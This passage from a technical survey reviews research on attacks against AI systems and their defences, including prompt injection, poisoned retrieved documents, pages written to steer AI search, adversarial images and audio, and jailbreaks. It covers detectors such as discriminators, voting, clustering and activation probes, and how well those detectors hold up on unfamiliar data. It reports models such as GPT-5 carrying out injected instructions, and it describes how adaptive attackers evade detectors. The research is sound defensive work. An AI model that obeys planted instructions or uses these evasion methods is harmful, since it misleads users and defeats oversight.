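*INFUSE* tests more recent models, including GPT-5.4, on realistic tasks that involve running commands and editing files. It compares models without varying how long each one reasons, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier results. But it shows that strong reasoning models remain vulnerable. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate part of the job and carried it out while also completing the user's task.

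The benchmark also supports Wu and colleagues' view that a clear rule matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested a subset of especially successful attacks on five models. Adding explicit warnings against injected instructions to the models' prompts reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. In experiments that combine longer reasoning with a rule against following injected instructions, the rule may therefore account for much of the protection.

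More recent evidence suggests that reasoning helps models respond safely to harmful requests when the harm is hard to find. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model connects pieces of information scattered through a long text. Across text lengths, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. With no extra text around the pieces, it rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and hardly changed at high. Reasoning helped little in Wu and colleagues' test, where the purpose of each request was explicit and the model had only to decide whether to refuse.

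Some jailbreaks exploit a model's reasoning by presenting a harmful goal as a series of legitimate steps. *Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) describes a defense that limits reasoning for suspicious requests instead of extending it. Another model first extracts the user's request from the surrounding material and estimates the risk. The system blocks high-risk requests, answers low-risk ones normally, and processes ambiguous ones using a cleaned-up prompt and a small reasoning budget.

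One such jailbreak succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro every time without a defense and 12% of the time with this defense. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the wrongful refusal rate rose only from 11.4% to 12.0%. Because the system also rewrites prompts and checks answers, these figures do not show how much the smaller budget contributes.

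## Detecting false documents in retrieved material

A planted falsehood, such as a page with the wrong museum hours, is harder to detect than a planted instruction because it can be fluent, relevant and free of commands. To catch it, a detector needs evidence about whether the statement is true or about who published it.

Tests for improbable text help only when the attacker has inserted odd tokens to make a document easier to retrieve. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports removing over 90% of poisoned content by finding tokens to which a language model assigns low probability in context. Fluent falsehoods contain no such tokens. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) compares 300 forum-style snippets containing planted promotional text with 300 clean ones of the same length. The planted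 snippets had lower perplexity on average, so a filter for high perplexity would rate a planted snippet as more suspicious than a clean one only about a third of the time.

The answering model's confidence is just as misleading. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. Answers based on poisoned documents were more confident and more similar to each other than answers based on clean ones. Self-checks that look for disagreement would therefore tend to accept the answers based on poisoned documents.

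### Training a discriminator with the answering model

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, tried to teach a model to recognize altered documents while it learned to answer questions. They started from FiD, in which an encoder turns each retrieved document, together with the question, into a set of vectors, and a decoder reads the vectors of all the documents and writes an answer. They added a discriminator, a single-layer network that reads each document's vectors and estimates the probability that somebody has altered the document.

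For training examples, they took documents that contained the correct answer and replaced it with a random name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The answering loss, L_qa = −log p(y | H), is low when the decoder gives the correct answer *y* a high probability, given the vectors *H* of all the documents. It keeps the model trained on its main task.
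- The classification loss, L_bce, is the average cross-entropy of the discriminator's verdicts on the individual documents. It teaches the encoder to record signs of alteration in its vectors.
- The contrastive loss compares documents retrieved for the same question. With p(d) as the discriminator's score for "altered", it is L_contra = −log(Σ exp(p(d)) over altered documents / Σ exp(p(d)) over all documents).

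Suppose one of five documents is altered. If the discriminator gives all five a score of 0.5, the contrastive loss is −log(1/5), or 1.61. If it gives the altered document 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss falls to 1.03. This loss keeps the more numerous original documents from dominating training.

The discriminator improves answers without removing any documents, because the decoder reads the same vectors and can learn to give less weight to documents that look altered. In a test on 256 questions with 35% of documents altered, training with the answering loss alone produced exactly correct answers to 28.1% of questions. Adding the classification loss raised this to 35.9%, and adding the contrastive loss as well raised it to 38.3%, a further gain of about six questions.

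The next table shows results on the full test set of Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Each model received five documents per question. GPT-3.5 was prompted without further training. One version of the prompt included instructions to find and ignore altered documents, and another included the output of FiD's discriminator.

| Documents altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to find altered documents | GPT-3.5 given the discriminator's verdicts |
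|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.0% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

With 35% of documents altered, the discriminator raised FiD's accuracy from 30.6% to 36.4%, still far below the 63% it reached on clean documents. GPT-3.5 answered 36.8% of the questions correctly with no documents at all, so at the 35% level it would have done better without retrieval, even with the discriminator's help.

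The discriminator missed many altered documents but raised few false alarms. With 25% of documents altered, its precision was 95.8% and its recall 64.8%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1%. GPT-3.5 on its own had a precision of 32.3% and a recall of 51.0%. Flagging documents at random would have given a precision of 25%.

If only one retrieved document in 10,000 were planted, fewer than 1% of the discriminator's flags would be correct at the same error rates. Lowering the weight of a flagged document does less damage than blocking a user, but an operator could not treat such a flag as proof of an attack.

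Swapping names can also leave inconsistencies that reveal the alteration. In one altered document, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret, but his wife was still named Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of a sample of swapped documents. They therefore had GPT-4 write more coherent falsehoods, and trained a new discriminator on similar ones from GPT-3.5. It detected GPT-4's documents about as well as before, with a precision of 96.6% and a recall of 63.1% at the 25% level. Although it detected most of the false documents, it now barely improved FiD's answers on Natural Questions. On the 256-question sample with 35% of documents altered, accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 30.1%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it rose from 35.9% to 48.1%.

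### What has changed with newer models

Among the models compared so far, small trained detectors outperform general models that are only prompted. Ren and colleagues asked several open models whether a set of five documents contained poisoned ones. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.85, the 14-billion-parameter version 0.73, and the newer Qwen3 30B only 0.57. The researchers suggest that larger models accept retrieved text more readily. A model that accepted text too readily would flag too few sets, but Qwen3's F1 of 0.70 is close to what a detector would get by flagging every set, so its scores don't fit that explanation well.

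*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent models on a related task, deciding whether somebody had rewritten a web page so that AI search tools would cite it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had F1 scores of 0.776 and 0.771, barely above the 0.770 for flagging every page. Their advantage was clearer in accuracy, since they labelled about 75% of pages correctly and flagging every page would have managed 63%. A small classifier trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.944. Flash and Haiku are fast, low-cost models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

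Even a model with better general knowledge cannot rely on memory to check claims about a product launched last month, and questions about recent events are a main reason for retrieving documents.

### Answering from each document separately

Another approach is to limit how much any one document can influence the answer, without deciding which documents are false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each document, using only that document, so a planted document can corrupt only the answer based on it. A program then combines the answers.

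For a multiple-choice question, the program can count each document as a vote for the answer it supports. Suppose that of ten documents, seven support the true answer, one supports a false one, and two support neither. An attacker who can replace two documents does the most damage by replacing two that support the true answer with two that support the false one. The true answer still wins, five to three. Replacing three documents this way produces a four-to-four tie, and replacing four makes the false answer win, five to three.

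In general, if the true answer has *a* votes and its closest rival has *b*, no replacement of *r* documents can change the winner as long as

a − b > 2r

The factor of two arises because each replacement can move a vote from one side to the other. The wording of the planted documents does not matter, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system. But it only protects an answer that was already winning. For example, if most honest pages give an outdated opening time, the vote will return that time.

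Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest peak is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each word at most once per answer. It then has the model write a final answer from only the frequent words. With the default settings and ten usable answers, a word has to appear in at least two of them, so an attacker needs two planted documents to introduce a new word.

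The other version combines the answers while the model is writing. For every possible next word, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns based on each document. One document can add at most 1 to a word's total. If the leading word totals 6.2 from the clean documents and the runner-up totals 1.5, four planted documents cannot reverse the order.

Xiang and colleagues tested the small open model Mistral 7B on 100 short-answer questions about recent news, with ten web pages per question. With no attack, the keyword version answered 71% correctly. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one planted page. This figure is much lower than 71% because the proof must cover the worst possible page. Under an actual poisoning attack, the keyword version still answered 72% correctly, while an ordinary system's accuracy fell to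 16%.

The proof requires clean documents and a known correct answer, so it describes performance on a test set and cannot certify a live answer. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system, rather than ten times as long, because each call reads only one document. The method suits questions that a single document can answer. A question that needs facts from two pages would have to be split up first.

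Voting fails once the attacker controls enough of the retrieved set. If six of ten documents are planted and agree, the false answer wins by at least six votes to four. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the share of answers they could guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten pages were planted. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with a provable guarantee, combines answers from small random subsets of the documents. Its default test includes only one poisoned text among eight.

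### Looking for documents that agree too closely

An attacker who plants many documents to support one false answer usually produces them in the same way, so they tend to resemble one another. Several detectors look for groups of similar documents and treat very close agreement as a sign of an attack, unlike voting, which takes agreement as a sign of truth.

*GuardRAG*, by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), works on embeddings, numerical representations of whole documents in which similar texts lie close together:

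1. It retrieves ten documents where an ordinary system would retrieve five, and drops near-duplicates.
2. It measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbor and sorts these distances.
3. It finds the largest gap between consecutive distances and takes the midpoint as a threshold. If five documents have distances of 0.30 to 0.34 and five have distances of 0.62 to 0.75, the threshold is 0.48. A threshold above a preset limit means that no group stands out, and GuardRAG then removes nothing.
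4. It uses the threshold to merge nearby documents into clusters.
5. It scores every cluster of three or more documents and removes the one with the highest score.

The score is

S = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × 1 / average distance from the cluster's center

Suppose five planted documents have a relevance of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.2. Their score is about 7.6. Three genuine documents with a relevance of 0.80 and an average distance of 0.4 score about 2.8, so GuardRAG removes the planted group.

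Jiao and colleagues tested the method with five poisoned documents per question. The ranges in the table cover three collections of questions. The first two attacks come from PoisonedRAG, a widely used method for writing poisoned documents.

| Attack | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | GPT-5 answers containing the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, published texts | 95–100% | 3–10% | 0–6% |
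| PoisonedRAG, optimized for the search system | 87–99% | 1–8% | 0–10% |
| PoisonCraft | 98–99% | 0–1% | 3–13% |

The last column overstates the attackers' success, because it counts any answer that contains the false phrase. In the case where 13% of GPT-5's answers contained the false phrase, 99% contained the correct one, so at least 12% contained both. Some of these may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

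GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three documents, so one or two planted documents pass. It can also flag genuine documents that form a tight group, for instance when several newspapers print the same agency report. *TrustRAG* (2025), an earlier clustering detector, sorts the documents into two groups and looks for a suspiciously dense one. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that TrustRAG flags many harmless texts. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that defenses of this kind, which delete many documents, can make attacks succeed less often. But the answers became substantially less useful on benchmarks that depend on retrieved documents, such as NeoQA.

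*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a related method that finds the words that most influence the model's answer and flags the retrieved set if the same words recur across documents. Accurate documents about the same fact also share key words, so such a method depends heavily on a further check of the recurring words.

### Attention to individual documents

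Other detectors, like probes, examine the answering model's internal activations. *RevPRAG* (2024) trains a classifier on the model's activations as it answers from clean or poisoned documents. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) explores detection without examples of attacks. It records activations and answers for clean documents, then applies a statistical test for outliers when a document changes.

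D-SCAN, the detector that Ren and colleagues propose, measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the documents. It adds up the attention that the answer gives to each document, divides by the document's length, and rescales the results to weights *w* that sum to 1. It then computes their entropy:

H = −Σ w × log w

For five documents with equal weights, the entropy is 1.61. If two planted documents receive 40% each and the other three split the rest equally, it falls to 1.27. D-SCAN feeds the entropy and similar measurements to a linear classifier.

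In the tests, two of five documents were poisoned, a group too small for GuardRAG. D-SCAN's AUROC on three benchmarks was 0.83 to 0.93 when it measured ten answers per question and 0.80 to 0.88 when it measured one. RevPRAG scored 0.71 to 0.75 on the same benchmarks. D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer.

All three benchmarks consist of questions that require facts from several documents, so a model working from clean documents has to spread its attention. For a question about opening hours, one page may contain the whole answer, so concentrated attention would be normal. D-SCAN might raise many more false alarms on such questions.

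### Web pages written to steer AI search

Companies usually restrict who can add to their document collections, but AI search tools retrieve pages that almost anyone can publish. An industry called generative engine optimization (GEO) helps clients get their pages cited in AI answers. Much of this work is ordinary marketing, and an optimized page may be accurate.

Planted material can reach answers quickly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts about a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. They also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one platform cited a vendor-published page within an hour. The vendor test was a single purchase. Neither invented subject had genuine pages to compete with, so displacing a well-documented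 fact would probably be harder.

Chu and colleagues estimated how many web pages are optimized for AI search. They trained a classifier on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when somebody optimizes a page this way, but stay the same when a language model only polishes the writing. It flagged 8.9% of the 10,095 pages that Google Search and a Gemini-based search tool returned for 1,000 real queries. Among pages with a known last-modified date, the flagged share was 7.0% for 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

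These estimates are uncertain because the classifier still does not fully separate optimization from AI writing. On unoptimized test pages, its false-positive rates for AI-written and human-written text differed by 10.8 percentage points. The higher rate must therefore be at least 10.8%, which is more than the 8.9% of pages that the study reports as optimized. If the higher rate is for AI-written text, some of the rise since 2024 may only reflect the growing number of AI-written pages.

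In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one commercial network across three Chinese publishing platforms. They analyzed 1,985 accounts and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to them. In October 2026 they put shopping questions and similar requests for recommendations to nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the retrievable pages that the assistants cited. Including copies on other sites and every page that names the client in question raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

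In a second set of questions, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. Clients that published more were not named more often, so these figures do not show that the articles caused the recommendations. The assistants handled planted claims differently. Articles for one client, a bicycle brand, called it the "king" of a traditional ranking of makers. Baidu's assistant repeated this in two of three runs, and Gemini did too in its answer. Google's AI Overviews named a different brand as king and said the client's title came from commercial promotion.

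### Evidence about the publisher

The simplest way to use information about sources is to exclude sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, in an open research agent called Co-STORM. The number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, but the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that a language model assigned these scores and that the scores mostly reflect how well a report is written. Blocking also removes useful first-hand accounts, and it misses false pages on other sites.

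Having a language model screen every retrieved page instead would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61% in the three agents studied. Screening only pages from open platforms would increase it by 7% to 11%. Checking the finished report can't replace screening, because reports containing a planted recommendation differed by only a sentence or two from clean reports on the same question.

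Tang and colleagues judge accounts by how they publish. Their rule assigns an account to the network if it has been active since the start of 2025 and shows at least one of three patterns:

- It promotes several clients.
- It shares titles with another account that promotes the same client.
- It posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

On 72 hand-labelled accounts, the rule's precision and recall were both 92.3%. With a sample this small, the true precision could be anywhere from 83% to 97%.

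These patterns may persist even when the articles change. In March 2026, a Chinese television program exposed the use of ranked lists to promote products. By September, 18% of the network's articles on one platform had a ranking in the title, down from 50% the previous December, as other formats replaced them. A classifier trained on ranking articles might have missed the new ones, but the accounts could still be recognized by their shared titles and timing. Platforms can see this information more easily than AI companies can. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search.

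Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence. This would also address the main weakness of voting. Suppose six of ten retrieved pages come from one network and recommend brand A, three independent pages recommend brand B, and one recommends nothing. A simple vote favors A by six to three. If the six pages count as one source, B wins by three to one. Mistakes would also do less harm than with clustering methods that delete documents, because six newspapers that print the same agency report would still have one vote between them.

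A person who plants a single page from a new account leaves no such pattern. The best remaining evidence for the museum's opening hours is a source with direct knowledge, such as the museum's own website.

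## Detecting manipulated images and audio

A museum's website may show its opening hours in a photograph of a sign. An attacker could change the photograph's pixels so slightly that visitors still read ten o'clock but an AI assistant reads noon. The attacker could also add a written instruction to the picture for AI assistants to recommend a paid tour. These attacks leave different traces, and a detector for one usually misses the other.

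### How a model reads an image

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns them into vectors. A connecting module converts these into vectors of the same form as word embeddings. The language model processes the converted vectors, not the pixels, in one sequence with the user's question. InstructBLIP, an open model, uses 32 of these vectors to represent the whole picture.

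Each pixel has three color values from 0 to 255. In several experiments the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice. The effect on the vectors can be far larger, because many tiny changes can add up. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 150,528 color values. Suppose an encoder rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and added them up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight would shift the total by 47. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.12. Real encoders are more complicated, but an attacker with access to the model can use gradients to find which way to change each value.

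Text written into an image works differently because the model reads the image correctly, and the harm comes from following the written instructions. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a trade-off for attackers, since more visible text works more reliably but is easier for a person to notice.

### Redrawing the image from its description

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, look for a mismatch between an image and the target model's description of it:

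1. The target model describes the image.
2. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the description alone.
3. One or more image encoders turn both pictures into vectors, and the software computes their average cosine similarity.
4. It flags the image if the similarity is below a threshold.

If altered pixels make the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator draws a bus from that description, and the result looks little like the original photograph. With BLIP-2 as the target model, the average similarity between the input and generated images was 0.76 for clean inputs and 0.52 for attacked ones.

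With five encoders, the basic version caught 78% to 91% of attacked images across four target models and two types of attack, but it also flagged 9% to 22% of clean images. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. Where attacks are rare, nearly all flagged images would be clean.

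A variant picks the generator and encoders at random and adds noise to the encoders' parameters. Its accuracy was 81% to 99% on six of the seven vision-language models but only 67% on MiniGPT-4. Fares and colleagues measured 85% for JailGuard on that model. Clean and attacked images had average similarities of 0.65 and 0.56 on MiniGPT-4, too close for a threshold to separate them well.

The full check takes about 15 seconds per image. Drawing the new picture in fewer steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds but makes the check somewhat less accurate. The method would probably miss the altered museum sign, because image generators draw small lettering unreliably and changing the hour doesn't make the sign look like a different object.

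In two tests, adaptive attackers tried to make the redrawn picture resemble the altered one. In the main test, which used only ten pairs of images and target outputs, detection accuracy was over 98% with seven or more encoders. But in the second, which used a different attack objective, accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%, depending on which encoders the system used and how many of them the attacker knew. To evade detection, these attackers had to accept descriptions from the model that were further from what they wanted than those an ordinary attack produced.

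### Reading the model's internal state

Reading activations is much faster than generating an image. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scores images much as PVDetector scores text. It uses the average difference between the target model's final-layer activations for attacked images and for clean ones as a direction, and a new image's score is the component of its activation along that direction. The threshold is the average score of all the training images. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, averaging 4 and 1 respectively, the threshold is 2.5.

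The attacks were jailbreaks, in which altered pixels led the model to give harmful answers. The method labelled 83.1% of inputs correctly on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, and a check on LLaVA took 0.14 seconds. Half the inputs were clean, so the rates of false alarms and missed attacks on LLaVA average about 17%. Huang and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked, so their figures measure detection of successful attacks.

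In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use the model's attention to detect attacked images instead. They ask the model an unrelated question about the image, such as whether it contains a clock, and ignore the answer. For each of the 32 image vectors at each of InstructBLIP's 32 layers, they record how much attention the first word of the answer gives it, taking the highest value among the attention heads. A simple classifier, trained on 5,000 clean images and attacked versions of them, then uses the resulting 1,024 numbers to label the image as clean or attacked. The check requires one extra run of the model.

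On the type of attack used in training, PIP caught 96.5% of attacked images and flagged 1% of clean ones. On another type, it caught every attacked image but flagged 10% of clean ones. With ten clean images for every attacked one, half of its flags in that test were wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the unfamiliar attack. That explanation is incomplete, because a fixed classifier gives a clean image the same label regardless of which attacks are in the test.

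More recent work tests a wider range of attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP, which gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder. The detector compares an image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and repeats this for three slightly shifted, blurred or recolored copies. It condenses the similarities into 43 measurements, which a small network uses to classify the image as adversarial or clean. Checking an image takes about 30 milliseconds.

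The table gives the range of AUROC scores over the models and image collections tested.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attack type used in training, five types | 0.910–0.9995 |
| Four other attack types, after training on one | 0.901–0.998 |
| Attackers who also optimize against the detector | 0.769–0.860 |

In one setting, the detector caught 92.9% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. A simpler score, CLIP's confidence in its top label, did better than the detector on four of the five attacks for one combination of model and image collection. The target models only label images, so the results may not carry over to models that hold a conversation.

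Four detectors that measure an image's position among clean embeddings fell to average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75 against the same attackers. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses similar measurements and reports that it remains effective against adaptive attackers. Results can vary this much between adaptive attacks, so calling a detector "robust to adaptive attacks" means little without describing the attack.

### Internal signals of written instructions

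Activations can also show that an image contains a written attack. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) runs a model once on the input and compares the last-token activation with those of about 65,000 labelled examples. At each of several layers, it finds the most similar examples, usually 3 to 11. If 9 of 11 are attacks, that layer's score is 0.82. The detector averages the layers' scores and applies a threshold.

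The table shows results on images of text that contain jailbreaks or prompt injections. *HiddenDetect* (2025) measures how closely a model's activations match a direction associated with refusing. The last two rows show results for general models that simply judge the input.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Injections missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
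| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |

Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, yet the Phi-3.5 version flagged 11% of harmless test images. Another configuration for Phi-3.5 had an F1 of 0.99 with no false alarms. The Gemma 3 version missed all 140 images from one source of injections but only 1% of those from another, a difference that is not visible in its averages. The attacks came from fixed collections and did not adapt to the detector. The harmless images came from visual question-answering benchmarks, so part of SALLIE's success may come from recognizing pictures of text.

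The two general models did much worse on images than on text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an F1 of 0.97 on written attacks and 0.54 on attacks in images. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap.

SALLIE does not require a generated answer, but it takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to run on an image, not counting the image encoder, because it looks up similar examples.

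### Reading out the text

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) points out that text can reach a model as tokens or as patches of an image. An ordinary text filter receives only the tokens. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the lettering in an image into text, which any text classifier can then score. This requires one OCR pass plus the classifier. The method cannot detect altered pixels in a photograph without lettering, and it can miss faint or distorted words.

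*SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for screenshots, reverses the contrast in parts of the image to make the text easier for OCR to read. It then searches the extracted text for phrases that urge the reader to act.

A PDF can contain text that does not show on the page, which is one way to hide a prompt from a human referee. According to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a detector that reads only the file's text may miss words that exist only as pixels, while one that relies on OCR may miss hidden text. *PhantomLint* (2025) uses both methods. It first looks for text that resembles a prompt, then checks whether OCR of the page is consistent with that text. The first step alone would flag many papers about prompt injection, which quote prompts openly.

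*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) compared searching OCR text for a list of suspicious phrases with prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to examine the image and explain its verdict. On 2,000 attack images, the phrase search caught 88.3% and Gemini caught 98.9%. Neither flagged any of 1,072 harmless images, but 1,000 of those were photographs of yoga poses. The test is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on web pages, which are full of text.

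They also tried a visual noise check taken from SnapGuard, without its text-reading part. It flagged every image, harmless or not.

### Visible text and invisible changes on web pages

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test with 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, all from web pages or screenshots of them. The table shows the share of attacks caught. The altered images contain pixel changes that people are unlikely to notice, while the pop-ups and forum posts contain readable text.

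| Detector | Pop-ups | Forum posts | Altered product photos | Altered page pixels | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 75.5% | 92.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, fine-tuned | 57.9% | 57.1% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| JailGuard | 8.3% | 3.6% | 13.1% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Any of five detectors | 84.7% | 100% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o detected readable attacks well and raised few false alarms, but no single detector caught more than about 13% of either kind of altered image. Combining all five detectors helped somewhat but flagged nearly one in seven harmless images. The attackers did not optimize these images against the detectors.

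Li and Li report a far better result on the altered page pixels. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 499 of 500 such screenshots when prompted to examine the visual texture separately from the text, compared with 66.2% with their ordinary prompt. The special prompt lists unnatural grain and greenish or purple tints as signs of an attack, so it may work only on noise that looks like this. All 500 harmless images passed, but they came from the same collection of mostly yoga photographs, so the rate of false alarms on real screenshots is unknown.

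*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) shows that subtle changes to an image can also mislead a general model used to judge it.

### Audio

Audio models also convert their input into vectors, so an attacker can alter a recording's signal or speak an instruction. A system could transcribe the recording and run a text classifier on the transcript, much as it could use OCR to check text in an image. This could catch spoken instructions, but not an attack that works through tone of voice or added noise.

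Evidence on detecting manipulated audio is limited, and most of it concerns jailbreaks. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defenses on ten open models and found that current defenses make models more robust but less useful on harmless requests.

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's middle layers often contain information about a request's risk even when the model goes on to comply. They placed a detector in those layers. When it finds a risk, it switches on adapters, which are small networks added to later layers that make the model more likely to refuse. Across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

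This result is for the detector and adapters together, so it doesn't give the detector's own true-positive and false-positive rates. It also doesn't cover altered recordings that produce a false transcript, such as one that changes a meeting time from five to nine.

### Prompts for image generators

With a text-to-image model, the adversarial input is text and the harmful output is a picture. *SafeGuider* (2025) distinguishes filters that check the prompt before generation from those that check the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, for example, replaces a picture it classifies as unsafe with a black one. Checking the picture can catch a harmful result however the prompt is worded, but only after the system has used the computation needed to generate it.

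Both kinds of filter can fail against simple attacks. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that prompts in ordinary language got past the safeguards in up to 74.47% of attempts. That figure is for whole systems, so it does not show how often each filter failed or how many harmless prompts each would block.

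## Testing detectors on unfamiliar data

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests on data similar to the detector's training data. Operators need to know how well a detector will work on documents and tool outputs its developers never saw. The difference can be large. For example, AttnDA's AUROC on AgentDojo fell from 0.94 to 0.62 when it was trained on synthetic sentences instead of AgentDojo's own examples.

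### How a random split flatters a detector

Developers usually test a detector by pooling all the labelled examples, training on a random four-fifths and measuring performance on the remaining fifth. Cross-validation repeats this until each fifth has been the test set once. Although no test example appears in training, the two sets still share authors, formats and topics, because the same people or programs produced both.

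Suppose all the attacks come from a game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password, and all the harmless texts are company emails. A classifier can score 100% by recognizing emails. It would then let through an injection hidden in an email and flag a harmless question about passwords.

Near-copies add to the problem. In one of their company's tests of its own detector, described in *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) group texts whose five-character sequences overlap by about 80% or more, and keep each group on one side of the split. Shire and Kim likewise keep all the paraphrases and disguised versions of a text together in PIDS-Bench. These steps stop near-copies from appearing on both sides, but texts on the two sides can still share a style. Shire and Kim's best detector still had an F1 of 0.997 on test examples built from templates and 0.983 on those from public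 datasets.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester holds back a whole dataset instead of a random sample. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, the tester trains K detectors, training detector i on every dataset except Dᵢ and scoring it only on Dᵢ. Recognizing a text's source doesn't help the detector, because it saw no texts from that source in training.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied this test to linear probes. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets not used in training. On three other models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

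Six of the datasets have an official test portion, which allows a separate comparison for each one. The two accuracy figures come from different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
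| Enron | Company emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

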